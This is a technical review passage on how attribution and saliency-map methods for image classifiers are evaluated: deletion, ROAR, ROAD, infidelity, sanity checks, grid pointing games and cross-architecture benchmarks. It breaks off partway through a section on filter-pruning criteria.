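Scattering thousands of grey pixels across a photograph creates sharp edges that no training photograph had. The class score may then fall because the evidence is gone, or because the network responds unpredictably to the new pattern. Removing the pixels selected by a speckled map creates far more of these edges than removing the same number selected by a compact one.

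No simple replacement value avoids the problem. Gevaert and colleagues note that replacing pixels with the average colour barely changes those already close to it, and that a large region of constant colour can preserve the outline of whatever it covers. Random values destroy more information but add more sharp edges, while blurring adds fewer edges but leaves some information behind. Gevaert and colleagues limit these effects by deleting at most 15% of the pixels.

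Remove-and-retrain (ROAR) avoids testing a classifier on kinds of images it was not trained on. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) describes removing the top t% of pixels from the training images, training a new classifier on the altered images, and repeating with larger values of t. If the maps mark the important pixels, accuracy should fall sharply as t rises.

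However, the new network may use different evidence from the original. Suppose that two patches of every image show the class equally well, and the original network uses only the left one. A correct map marks only the left patch. When that patch is removed, the new network learns to use the right one and loses no accuracy, so the correct map gets a poor score, while a map that marks both patches gets a good one. ROAR therefore tests which pixels are informative in the data, not only which ones the original network uses. The shape of the removed region can also reveal the class, for example if a grey region has the outline of a bird. Gevaert and colleagues leave ROAR out of their comparison for these reasons.

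ROAD (remove and debias) keeps the original network and makes the removal less conspicuous. It replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, solving for all the removed pixels together, and then measures the network's accuracy on the filled images. Any such imputation may restore the removed evidence from its surroundings. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a network that recognizes a husky by the snow behind it. An image generator that fills in the removed snow produces more snow, so the evidence remains. ROAD's simpler averaging could also restore a smooth background.

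### Infidelity, the Gini index and overlap

Infidelity tests the sizes of the attributions as well as their order. It draws random perturbations $I$, subtracts each from the image, and compares the actual change in the class score with the change that the attributions $a$ predict:

$$\text{Infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\bigl(a \cdot I - [F(x) - F(x - I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

Lower scores are better. The product $a \cdot I$ is defined for attributions that are slopes, so attributions that already include the pixel's value must be converted first. Gevaert and colleagues also multiply the attributions by a scaling factor so that methods with different units can be compared. They use 1,000 perturbations per image, which either replace the whole image with a noisy baseline or remove random squares.

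Infidelity depends on the choice of perturbations. At the input (2, 1), attributions of 0 and 0 have an infidelity of zero if each perturbation removes one feature, although removing both features lowers the output by 1. Faithfulness correlation, a related measure, removes random sets of pixels and correlates the fall in the class score with the sum of those pixels' attributions.

The Gini index measures the sparsity of a map. With the absolute attributions sorted from smallest to largest, $a_{(1)} \le \dots \le a_{(n)}$,

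$$G = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{n} (2k - n - 1)\,a_{(k)}}{n \sum_{k=1}^{n} a_{(k)}}.$$

The Gini index measures how concentrated the attributions are in a few pixels. It is 0 if all pixels have equal attributions and almost 1 if a single pixel in a large image has all the attribution. Four pixels with attributions of 0, 0, 1 and 3 give 10/16, or about 0.63. The index is calculated from the attributions alone, without using the network.

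Overlap takes the set $T$ of the $k$ most salient pixels and compares it with another set $P$, using intersection over union:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|T \cap P|}{|T \cup P|}.$$

$P$ can be a region known to contain the evidence, as in the grid-based localization tests of the next section, or the $k$ most salient pixels of a second map. Gevaert and colleagues paste an adversarial patch, a pattern designed to change the prediction, into the image and use the patch as $P$. Two sets of equal size that share half their pixels have an IoU of 1/3, and two random sets that each cover 10% of the image have an IoU of about 0.05.

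The table gives the question that each measure answers and an explanation that could pass without being correct.

| Measure | What a good score indicates | Bad explanation that could score well |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion, AOPC | Removing the top pixels quickly lowers the class score | Random scattered pixels, whose removal disrupts the whole image |
| Insertion | The top pixels quickly restore the class score | A smooth blob at the centre, where the object usually is |
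| ROAR | A new network classifies poorly without the top pixels | A map of all informative pixels, including those the original network ignores |
| ROAD | The original network classifies poorly after imputation | An edge detector, since neighbouring pixels can't restore edges |
| Infidelity | The attributions predict the effects of the chosen perturbations | Zero for two redundant features, if each perturbation removes only one |
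| Gini index | A few pixels hold most of the attribution | One pixel chosen at random |
| IoU with a known region | The top pixels lie where the evidence is | A contrast detector, if the region is a high-contrast patch |
| IoU between two maps | Both maps highlight the same pixels | An edge detector that ignores both networks |

Robustness measures record how much the attribution map changes when slight noise is added to the image, so a method that returns the same map for every image gets a perfect score. One such measure, max-sensitivity, takes the largest change found.

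### Parameter-randomization tests

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, ran a more basic test of whether a map depends on the network at all.

1. Compute the map for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer with random ones and compute the map again.
3. Randomize the next layer back as well, and continue until every layer is random.
4. Compare each new map with the original.

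The original comparisons used the rank correlation between the two maps, the structural similarity index (SSIM) and a measure based on edge direction. A method passes if the similarity falls close to zero. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes a companion test that trains a network on random labels. Maps for that network should not highlight the parts of an image that distinguish the real classes.

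Adebayo and colleagues found that some popular methods did not depend on either the model or the data, and compared them to edge detectors, which need neither. Guided backpropagation failed the test, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the output of guided backpropagation by a Grad-CAM map. The plain gradient, integrated gradients and gradient times input passed.

Gradient times input is a less clear case than this suggests. The textbook describes a bird whose outline stays visible in these maps throughout the randomization. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) found in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* that multiplying by the input carries the image's structure into the map, so the results are similar whatever the network's parameters. Both verdicts can be correct, because random weights can change the signs of the gradients, which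 lowers the rank correlation. Pixels with large values still tend to get large products, so a display of absolute values will still show the bird.

Gevaert and colleagues summarize three criticisms of the test:

- Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that the result may depend on the task that the network learned, so a method could pass on one dataset and fail on another.
- Binder and colleagues (2023) show that channels with high activations are still likely to contribute strongly to the output after partial randomization. A correct map might then change little.
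- Hedström and colleagues (2023) show that uncorrelated noise minimizes the similarity measures, so the test may favour methods that are simply noisy.

None of these rejects the principle that a map should depend on the weights. Gevaert and colleagues respond by comparing the trained network's maps only with those of a fully random network, and count an absolute rank correlation above 0.2 as a failure. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed on all eight datasets. Score-CAM and XRAI, which scores image segments, failed on many datasets although their inventors had reported passes. Score-CAM's inventors had only inspected the maps by eye, and XRAI's had used only MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where it also passed for Gevaert and colleagues.

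Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, propose two revisions of the model parameter randomization test (MPRT). Smooth MPRT uses sampling to reduce the effect of noise on the comparison. Efficient MPRT replaces the similarity measure with a check of how much more complex the explanation becomes after full randomization. They report that both make the test more reliable. The older version is still used. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, randomizes layers from the deepest back and reports absolute rank correlations.

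### Agreement on a fixed network

Gevaert and colleagues compared 14 measures on more than a dozen attribution methods, using 256 correctly classified images from each of eight datasets. The networks ranged from a small convolutional network for digits to a ResNet-18 for ImageNet. Correlations between different measures were mostly low. The main exceptions were pairs in which one measure deletes the most important pixels first and the other deletes the least important first. These were so strongly correlated that computing both is largely redundant.

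Methods with coarse maps, such as Grad-CAM, and methods with fine maps, such as DeepLIFT, tended to do well on different measures. The coarse methods did better at covering the adversarial patch. This may be partly an artefact of the measure, which weights every pixel of the patch equally. If only a few of those pixels changed the prediction, a fine map that marked just those would get a low score.

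The ranking of the methods also varied between images and between datasets. DeepSHAP, which averages DeepLIFT over several baselines to approximate Shapley values, did better than DeepLIFT on 60–80% of ImageNet images by most measures. On MNIST, DeepLIFT did better on most images by almost every measure. Each dataset had its own network, so this reversal could come from the images or the networks.

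In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues applied 14 measures to nine attribution methods and to three dummy maps known to be bad explanations: random values, a Sobel filter (a simple edge detector) and a fixed blob at the centre of the image. The tests used 2,000 ImageNet images with ResNet-50 and VGG-16, and 2,000 CIFAR-10 images with another ResNet-50.

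No faithfulness measure consistently ranked all three dummies low. The random map ranked well on ResNet-50 under both deletion and a version of it that removes patches instead of pixels, probably because scattered removals damage the entire image. Another measure, which checks whether the class probability rises steadily as more important pixels are added, ranked the blob best or worst depending on the dataset. Stassin and colleagues observe that gradient methods, whose maps are speckled, usually outperform the others on these measures, and advise comparing only methods with similar maps.

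The Sobel filter and the blob scored poorly on the randomization test, as they should. But the random map scored well because it changes every time, which supports the criticism that noise can pass the test.

To compare measures, Stassin and colleagues used Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two measures put every pair of methods in the same order and −1 if they put every pair in opposite orders. No two faithfulness measures were significantly correlated on all networks and datasets. Correlation was much higher between measures with similar definitions. The Gini index and an entropy-based measure of complexity had a τ of at least 0.94 in every setting, so there is little reason to report both.

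### How the baseline changes the ranking

Stassin and colleagues also repeated the faithfulness tests with black, white and two kinds of random replacement pixels. For deletion, τ between two replacements was sometimes below 0.2, so fewer than about 60% of method pairs kept their order. Removing patches was far less sensitive to the choice of replacement, with τ always above 0.85.

The correlations of 0.75 to 0.87 that Gevaert and colleagues report on ImageNet between deletion scores with different replacement values don't necessarily contradict this, because they correlate scores across images and then average over methods. If an image has weak evidence for its class, its class score may fall quickly whatever colour replaces the pixels. That would produce a high correlation across images even if the order of the methods changed.

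Picard and colleagues tested more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50 with over 2,000 ImageNet images. Their main comparison of deletion and insertion used 11 baselines, and the deletion ranking of the methods changed greatly with the baseline.

Even for a linear model, the best attribution method can depend on how features are removed. Let $F(x) = x_1 + 3x_2$, with input (4, 1) and output 7. Setting a feature to zero lowers the output by the feature's weight times its value, which is 4 for $x_1$ and 3 for $x_2$, so $x_1$ should be removed first. If removal instead subtracts 1 from the feature's value, the output falls by the feature's weight, which is 1 for $x_1$ and 3 for $x_2$, so $x_2$ should be removed first. Gradient times input gives the best order in the first case, and the plain gradient does in the second.

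Picard and colleagues prove the result for zeros and state a similar one for added noise between 0 and 1, but the noise result appears to have the order reversed. The noise is never negative, so adding it to a feature with a positive weight raises the output, and altering features in ascending order of gradient gives the lowest deletion score. Their main point still holds because the best order depends only on the gradient.

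The insertion ranking was much more stable. Picard and colleagues measured how unfamiliar each altered image was by its distance from the nearest training image in the network's feature space. About 80% of the insertion score came from highly unfamiliar images, while most of the deletion score came from more familiar ones. Insertion therefore favours methods that quickly turn a blank image into something the network recognizes, so its ranking can be stable across baselines without measuring faithfulness. Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, a remedy proposed by other researchers, did not remove the dependence on the baseline.

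Baselines that removed more information also produced more unfamiliar images. The network usually predicted some class confidently even for an image made entirely of baseline pixels. Picard and colleagues instead generate a baseline image that brings the activations of the penultimate layer as close as possible to zero, which improves this trade-off. However, this baseline differs for every network, which complicates the comparison of dense and pruned networks discussed in a later section.

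### Disagreement without measurement error

Criteria can conflict even when no image is unfamiliar. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves this with a function of four features that are either present or absent. The output is 20 when all four are present, and removing one feature lowers it by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on which. The paper compares three explanations by infidelity, by the output lost when only the two top-ranked features remain, and by the output lost when those two are removed.

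| Attributions | Infidelity (lower is better) | Loss when only the top two remain (lower is better) | Loss when the top two are removed (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation does better than the other on one measure. The first exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but its top two features alone produce an output of only 1. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithfulness" is an incompletely specified requirement, and that the criterion should depend on the explanation's intended use. This explains why measures of different properties can conflict, but it doesn't justify the good rank that the deletion measure gives to random pixels.

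Kavak and Wachinger found similar conflicts in trained networks, using nine measures, three datasets and two networks. The next table shows five of the methods on ResNet-50 with 1,000 ImageNet images. Monotonicity is the correlation between the attributions of groups of pixels and the effect of perturbing them. Localization is the share of the 1,000 most salient pixels that fall inside the object's bounding box. Class similarity is how similar the maps are for the correct class and a random one, a comparison Sixt and colleagues also made. Lower class similarity is better.

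| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion | Monotonicity | Localization | Class similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.134 | 0.126 | 0.206 | 0.888 | 0.955 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.191 | 0.202 | 0.205 | 0.862 | 0.873 |
| Gradient times input | 0.086 | 0.105 | 0.279 | 0.690 | 0.541 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 0.123 | 0.126 | 0.074 | 0.733 | 0.489 |
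| Integrated gradients, 16 noise baselines | 0.040 | 0.271 | 0.231 | 0.867 | 0.305 |

Guided backpropagation had the best localization of all 16 configurations tested on this network, but its maps for different classes were nearly identical, so they show where the object is without explaining why the network chose a particular class. Guided Grad-CAM had the worst deletion score and the third-best insertion score. Gradient times input was best on monotonicity and second worst on insertion.

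Integrated gradients with 16 noise baselines did well on every measure, so the measures don't always conflict. But part of its lead may come from the colour that replaces removed pixels in the test. Kavak and Wachinger use the dataset's mean colour, which is close to the mid-grey average of the noise baselines. The method and the test therefore represent absent pixels in similar ways. A test that used black would be closer to the usual form of integrated gradients, which has a black baseline.

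### What a ranking on one network can establish

A ranking can show that one method finds pixels that affect the class score more than those found by another, for a particular network, set of images and way of removing pixels. The average score alone is not enough to compare methods. Gevaert and colleagues recommend paired statistical tests across images and reporting the share of images on which the better method wins. A method that wins on only slightly more than half of the images may not justify much more computation.

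The same tests can rule methods out. If a method scores no better than random pixels or an edge detector, the score is not evidence of faithfulness. A method whose maps barely change when the class or the weights change is unsuitable for studying the effects of pruning, however well it locates objects. Passing these tests is a minimum requirement, since a map can depend on the weights and still misrepresent what the network computes.

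One method's lead over the others is more convincing if it holds across several replacement values and across measures of different properties. Even then, the result applies only to the network tested. Pruning produces a different network, so researchers need to rank the methods again before assuming that the best one for the dense network is still the best.

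## Methods compared at the same layer of pretrained networks

Many rankings of attribution methods compare Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer with gradient methods at the pixels, which gives Grad-CAM the easier task. When Rao and colleagues applied every method at the same layers, much of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage disappeared. Their first comparison, in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022), used VGG-11 and ResNet-18. They later extended it to seven networks and added LRP.

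### The grid pointing game

A common localization test checks whether attributions fall inside a box around the object. This assumes that the network ignores the background, and networks often don't. The grid pointing game instead joins four images of different classes into a 2×2 grid and treats a whole cell as the right place. The network processes the grid as one image of 448×448 pixels, and the attribution method explains the score for one of the four classes. If $C_i$ is the cell with that class and $A^+(p)$ is the positive attribution at pixel $p$, the localization score is

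$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{p \in C_i} A^+(p)}{\sum_{p} A^+(p)}.$$

A map with all its positive attribution in the correct cell scores 1, and a uniform map scores 0.25. If positive attributions total 6 in the correct cell and 2, 1 and 1 in the others, the score is 0.6. Negative attributions don't count.

Rao and colleagues used only images that the network individually classifies with at least 99% confidence, so that each cell has strong evidence for its own class and little for the others. This can still fail, as when a grid contained two breeds of dog and the features of one dog also affected the score for the other dog's class. A map that highlights both dogs gets a lower score in such a grid, although it may describe the network correctly.

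### Disconnecting the cells

DiFull ("fully disconnected") removes this ambiguity. It runs each of the four images through the convolutional layers separately and gives each cell its own classification head. Each class score depends on only one cell, so any attribution to other cells is certainly wrong. Two opposite corners hold different images of the same class, to test whether a method marks the image the network used or anything that resembles the class.

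DiPart is a less artificial version of DiFull. The convolutions run over the whole grid, but each head pools only the positions that correspond to its own cell, so other cells can affect its output only where receptive fields cross the boundary. The results were very similar to those for DiFull. Gradient methods scored slightly lower near the input because they marked a narrow strip of the neighbouring cells, but those pixels can affect the head's output, so marking them is not necessarily an error.

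### Results at the input and the last convolution

The seven networks were VGG-11, VGG-19, ResNet-18, ResNet-152, ResNeXt, Wide ResNet and GoogLeNet, all trained on ImageNet. For each method, Rao and colleagues computed 2,000 attributions per test, with four on each of 500 grids for the grid pointing game and two on each of 1,000 grids for DiFull and DiPart. They did this at the input, a middle layer and the last convolutional layer, and stretched the hidden-layer maps to the size of the grid. The table summarizes the results.

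| Method | Grid game, input | Grid game, last convolution | DiFull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, guided backpropagation | Near chance | Noisy in VGG, uniform in the other networks | Near perfect |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Near chance | High | Near perfect |
| LRP with z-plus in the convolutions | High | High | Near perfect |
| Grad-CAM | Poor, below chance in VGG-19 | High | Marks a disconnected image of the same class |
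| Occlusion | Good on about half the grids | High | High |
| RISE | Inconsistent | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |

At the last convolution, gradient times input and integrated gradients localize about as well as Grad-CAM. This is expected for five of the seven networks, which have averaging heads. In those networks the three methods differ only in Grad-CAM's ReLU, which makes almost no difference because negative attributions don't count toward the grid score. The useful evidence therefore comes from the two VGG networks.

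The averaging head also explains why the plain gradient performs poorly at this layer in those five networks. The gradient's map is uniform, so each cell gets a quarter of the attribution.

The methods diverge closer to the input. Rao and colleagues measured localization at all depths and found that gradient times input and integrated gradients improved steadily towards the last layer, while Grad-CAM and Ablation-CAM localized poorly until close to the last layer. At the input of VGG-19, the activation-map methods other than Layer-CAM highlighted edges in all four cells of the grid, whatever the class. Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight for the whole grid, so it can separate the cells only if different feature maps respond to different classes. The feature maps near the input respond to edges and colours instead.

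Grad-CAM's single weight also causes its failure on DiFull. Suppose the top-left and bottom-right cells both contain a butterfly, and only the top-left one is connected to the class score. The gradient is zero in the bottom-right cell, but the single weight applies there too. If both butterflies activate the maps equally, each gets half the attribution and the score is 0.5. Layer-CAM avoids the problem because it keeps a separate weight for each position.

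Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, found the same fault without using grids. They trained a network similar to VGG that could not use the lower part of the image, and most activation-map methods still gave that part positive scores. They also showed mathematically that Grad-CAM does this on a simple masked network with its initial weights.

Occlusion does well on DiFull because covering a disconnected image can't change the class score. It does slightly worse at later layers, where the covering square is larger relative to the feature map and more often overlaps two cells. RISE does worse because each of its random masks affects several cells at once. When a mask leaves an important part of the image visible, every other visible part also gets credit. Using 6,000 masks instead of 1,000 gave similar results in the cases Rao and colleagues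 checked.

### Why one LRP configuration does well at every depth

LRP had the best results overall, but only with some propagation rules. The successful configuration used the epsilon rule in the fully connected layers and z-plus in all convolutions after the first. Rao and colleagues then replaced z-plus with the gamma rule and varied $\gamma$, which sets how much extra weight positive contributions get. Localization was poor with $\gamma$ between 0 and 0.01, especially at the input, but high at the larger values, including the common setting of 0.25 and the limit of infinity, where the gamma rule becomes z-plus.

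They attribute this to ignoring negative contributions, which preserves the sign of the attributions from the last layer. The epsilon rule already localizes well at that layer, with positive attributions mostly in the right cell. If the convolutions can pass on only positive shares, relevance that starts out positive stays positive down to the pixels. The input map therefore gets its localization from the last layer and omits the effect of negative contributions in the convolutions.

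This fits the finding by Sixt and colleagues that, under a similar mixture of rules, the final layers affect only the brightness of whole regions. The grid pointing game scores whole regions, so such a map can score well if each cell has the correct brightness, even though its detail is the same for every class.

LRP's near-perfect score on DiFull also depends on how the network is implemented. Rao and colleagues showed this with a modification that nobody would use in a real classifier. They inserted a linear layer before the classification head, with two extra units that sum the activations from the disconnected cells, one with a positive sign and one with a negative sign. The two units cancel in the next layer, so the network's output is unchanged, but LRP's z-plus rule ignores the negative one. If the genuine contributions to a unit add up to 5 and the extra ones are 95 and −95, the rule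 sends 95% of the relevance to cells that have no effect on the score. In the experiment, almost all the relevance moved to those cells.

### Smoothing attributions at the pixels

A method can find the evidence and still get a low grid score at the input. The score discards negative attributions before adding up the pixels, so noise lowers it. If attributions alternate between 3 and −1 in the correct cell and between 2 and −2 in the other three, the positive values alone give a score of 3/(3 + 2 + 2 + 2), or 0.33. Averaging each pair of neighbouring pixels before discarding the negatives leaves 1 in the correct cell and 0 elsewhere, which gives a score of 1.

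Rao and colleagues similarly blurred the finished maps with a Gaussian kernel whose standard deviation is a quarter of its width. On VGG-19, integrated gradients at the input, blurred with a kernel 257 pixels wide, localized better than Grad-CAM at the last layer. Unlike SmoothGrad, the blur needs no extra passes through the network, and on the grid game it usually worked better than SmoothGrad with 15 noisy copies of each image. On DiFull, the blur makes localization slightly worse because it spreads attribution across cell boundaries.

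The next table gives the rank correlation between the localization scores of Grad-CAM at the last layer and those of the blurred maps at the input. A high value means the two methods succeed and fail on the same grids.

| Kernel width (pixels) | Integrated gradients, VGG-19 | Integrated gradients, ResNet-152 | Gradient times input, VGG-19 | Gradient times input, ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
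| No blur | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 33 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| 65 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| 129 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| 257 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.07 |

Rao and colleagues suggest why blurring works. A ReLU network is linear in the region around any input, so gradient times input gives each pixel's exact contribution to the output, apart from biases. Adding up these contributions over an area as large as the receptive field recovers the network's local output. If the effective receptive field is small, a wide blur does roughly the same.

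But the blurring that produces this gain also removes detail. A kernel 129 pixels wide has a standard deviation of 32 pixels, twice the 16-pixel spacing between neighbouring units in VGG-19's last convolutional layer. The blurred maps are somewhat coarser than Grad-CAM's and lose the fine structure that is the usual reason for computing attributions at the pixels. Their remaining advantage is that they take the whole network into account and do much better on DiFull.

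### The effect of batch normalization

Blurring helped integrated gradients on both VGG and ResNet, but it hardly helped gradient times input on ResNet. Unlike VGG-19, ResNet has batch normalization, so Rao and colleagues repeated the test on a version of VGG-19 with batch normalization. Blurring with wider kernels did not systematically improve gradient times input on that network either.

They argue that batch normalization centres the inputs to the next layer around zero, which makes their signs close to random. Whether a contribution counts for or against the class then depends largely on the biases. Gradient times input assigns nothing to biases, and blurring the map can't recover their contribution. Integrated gradients may avoid this problem because its scores add up to the whole change in the output, including any part that depends on biases. The two versions of VGG-19 come from separate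 training runs, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of batch normalization, but it rules out ResNet's shortcuts as a necessary cause.

### How far the grid tests go

Neither test checks where attributions fall within the right cell. A map scores 1 even if it marks only one random pixel there, or only the background behind the object. Rao and colleagues therefore call a high DiFull score necessary but not sufficient for a good method. For example, the plain gradient scores almost perfectly on DiFull because disconnected pixels have zero gradient, but it is close to chance on the grid pointing game at the input.

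Scores at the last layer are also harder to interpret. The last feature maps of ResNet-152 have 14×14 positions for a whole grid, and stretching them to 448×448 pixels can move some attribution across cell boundaries. More importantly, the units in these maps have receptive fields much larger than the grid, so a unit above one cell can carry information from any of the others. A high score therefore shows that the influential activations are above the right cell, but not that the influential pixels are inside it. DiFull prevents this mixing by design, while the grid pointing game does not.

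Rao and colleagues describe the choice of layer as a trade-off. Scores near the input cover more of the network in finer detail but often localize poorly, while scores near the output cover less of it in coarser detail but often localize better. *Hidden Monotonicity* found a different pattern when it tuned the layer for several methods on VGG-16, using single photographs with object masks. For LRP with $\gamma = 0.25$, the localization score was 0.615 at the input and 0.577 at an intermediate layer, but the pixel-flipping score was better at the intermediate layer, at 2.26 against 1.92. Layer-CAM hit the object more often close to the input than at the intermediate layer, but its maps close to the input were about twice as sensitive to small changes in the image. The best layer thus depends on the method and the measure, so a comparison at one shared layer can still favour whichever method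 that layer suits.

### Ordinary and adversarially robust networks

In *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022) tested nine attribution methods on 12 ImageNet networks. Five were ordinary networks, and five had the same architectures but were robust, having been trained on images altered to fool them. The other two were ResNet-50s trained on a mixture of real and altered images using a procedure called AdvProp. The tests used 2,000 images and left out any whose object filled more than half the picture, because a simple blob at the centre can score well on those.

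One measure draws a box around the brightest part of the map and counts the box as correct if its overlap (intersection over union) with the human-drawn box is above 0.5. The table gives the average over the ordinary and robust networks. The two perturbation methods search for the image regions whose removal or preservation most affects the class score, and LIME estimates the effect of hiding image segments.

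| Method | Correct boxes (%) | Median time per image (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 62.3 | 34 |
| Extremal perturbation | 59.1 | 32,063 |
| RISE | 56.7 | 8,485 |
| Gradient | 47.0 | 26 |
| LIME | 45.5 | 7,234 |
| Integrated gradients | 45.0 | 196 |
| SHAP | 42.6 | 1,137 |
| Meaningful perturbation | 31.6 | 7,530 |

Grad-CAM and RISE were among the best three methods on all four measures, and Nourelahi and colleagues recommend Grad-CAM for an arbitrary network. That is reasonable advice for finding objects with little compute. But Grad-CAM again worked at the last layer and integrated gradients at the pixels, so the results are not evidence that Grad-CAM's formula is better than that of integrated gradients.

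RISE succeeds here but does poorly on grids, which are a different task. A smooth, diffuse map suits a photograph with one labelled object, but on a grid the method has to separate four objects that share the same random masks.

Robust training significantly improved the localization of the three gradient methods but made no significant difference to activation-map or perturbation methods. The robust networks have smoother gradients, so this result supports the view that noise accounts for much of the poor localization at the pixels. But robust training also greatly reduced accuracy, from 76.2% to 56.3% for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, so the robust networks may rely on different evidence from the ordinary ones. The AdvProp networks kept their accuracy, at about 77%, and their localization was between that of the ordinary and robust networks.

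Robust networks always scored better on deletion and ordinary networks always scored better on insertion, whichever family of methods produced the maps. Nourelahi and colleagues traced this to differences in the networks' confidence. The robust ResNet-50 gave the correct class an average probability of 0.56, against 0.89 for the ordinary one. Lower confidence usually lowers the average of the probability curve, which counts as good for deletion and bad for insertion. Across networks, mean confidence and mean deletion score had a rank correlation of 0.88. The researchers advise against using either measure to compare networks whose confidence differs.

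### Benchmarks across architectures

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) presents LATEC, a benchmark that covers 17 attribution methods and 20 measures. For images it uses ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B0 and a vision transformer. Expected Gradients, which averages integrated gradients over many baselines, did best overall. LATEC doesn't measure localization, and its results for LRP are almost the reverse of those on grids. On images, LRP ranked 11th or lower on 10 of the 11 faithfulness measures. These rankings combine all three architectures, and LRP works badly on the transformer, so they don't directly refute LRP's grid results on convolutional networks. But they do show that the best method at putting attribution in the right cell can be among the worst at predicting the effect of removing pixels.

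Klein and colleagues report that method rankings are usually similar across architectures, with activation-map methods and LRP as the main exceptions. They suspect that the last layers of different networks represent different things, and recommend averaging activation maps from several hidden layers. Grad-CAM localizes poorly before the last layer, so averaging might make its maps more consistent but less accurate.

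*On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) found that rankings of attribution methods could differ greatly between architectures, datasets and evaluation procedures, but were very consistent between checkpoints from the same training run.

In the most recent of these benchmarks, *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) also found that method rankings transferred weakly between networks. They compared 13 methods on ResNet-50 and seven transformer or hybrid networks, using 1,000 images and the ordinary pointing game, which checks whether the highest-scoring pixel falls inside the object's box. The average rank correlation between networks was 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Part of this disagreement may be noise, because eight of the 11 methods that apply to ResNet-50 scored at least 0.92 on it, so small differences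 decide their order.

The pointing game is also very easy on these images, because the boxes cover 59% of each image on average. Nishankar and colleagues therefore added a stricter measure, the share of attribution that falls inside the object's exact outline. The table compares the two measures. VarGrad is the variance of the gradient over noisy copies of the image. EfficientViT-B2 is a transformer with a simplified form of attention.

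| Method | Pointing game, ResNet-50 | Share inside the outline, ResNet-50 | Share inside the outline, EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| VarGrad | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Gradient times input | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Gradient | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Random | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Even the best maps for ResNet-50 put over 40% of their attribution outside the object. Some of that attribution may be correct, since the network can use the background. VarGrad at the pixels performs as well as Grad-CAM at the last layer, so Grad-CAM's lead over gradient methods on single photographs isn't general either. On EfficientViT-B2, Grad-CAM nearly fails, although it still has a 7×7 feature map. Nishankar and colleagues attribute the failure to attention that spreads information across all positions.

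How stable a method appears can depend greatly on the measure used, as the results for Expected Gradients show. In LATEC's image tests, it came first on three measures of relative stability but seventh of 17 methods on max-sensitivity. Nishankar and colleagues, who call the method GradientSHAP, measured robustness only by max-sensitivity and found it the second least stable of 11 methods on ResNet-50.

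Attribution quality depends on the details of a network as well as its general type. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2024) evaluated 23 methods with a deletion test designed to allow comparisons between networks, and found that standard design choices consistently raised or lowered attribution quality. *How to Probe* (2025) isolated the effect of the classification head by freezing the rest of a pretrained network and training only the final layer. Replacing the usual cross-entropy loss with binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, gave better localized attributions. The features were identical with both losses, so a change in a localization score can come entirely from the head.

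## Attribution scores as criteria for removing filters

Attribution methods can score hidden filters the same way they score pixels. Structured pruning is a direct check on these scores, because deleting the lowest-scoring filters should do little harm to the network if the scores are right.

### The filter-removal test

1. Run a set of reference images through the network and compute every filter's attribution for each image.
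2. Combine the attributions over the positions in the feature map and over the images, which gives one score per filter.
3. Delete the filters in ascending order of score, and record the accuracy or loss after each deletion.

Performance falls more slowly when the ranking is better. Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues compare this procedure to the faithfulness tests that delete pixels. Those tests require an arbitrary choice of replacement value, which this procedure avoids because structured pruning itself sets the deleted feature map to zero. Later layers may still receive unfamiliar activations, but here the resulting damage is part of what the test should measure.

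### Five criteria

*Shapley Values as a Principled Metric for Structured Network Pruning* (Ancona, Öztireli and Gross, 2020) compares five pruning criteria with random removal. Let $L$ be the loss on one image, $A_{i,p}$ the activation of feature map $i$ at position $p$, and $P$ the number of positions in the map.

- Weight norm: the sum of the absolute weights in the filter. It needs no images and assumes that small weights lead to small activations, which then have little influence.
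- Zero activation: the share of the time that the filter's ReLU is active. The literature usually reports the opposite, the average percentage of zeros (APoZ).
- Sensitivity: the total size of the loss gradient, $\sum_p |\partial L/\partial A_{i,p}|$, averaged over images.
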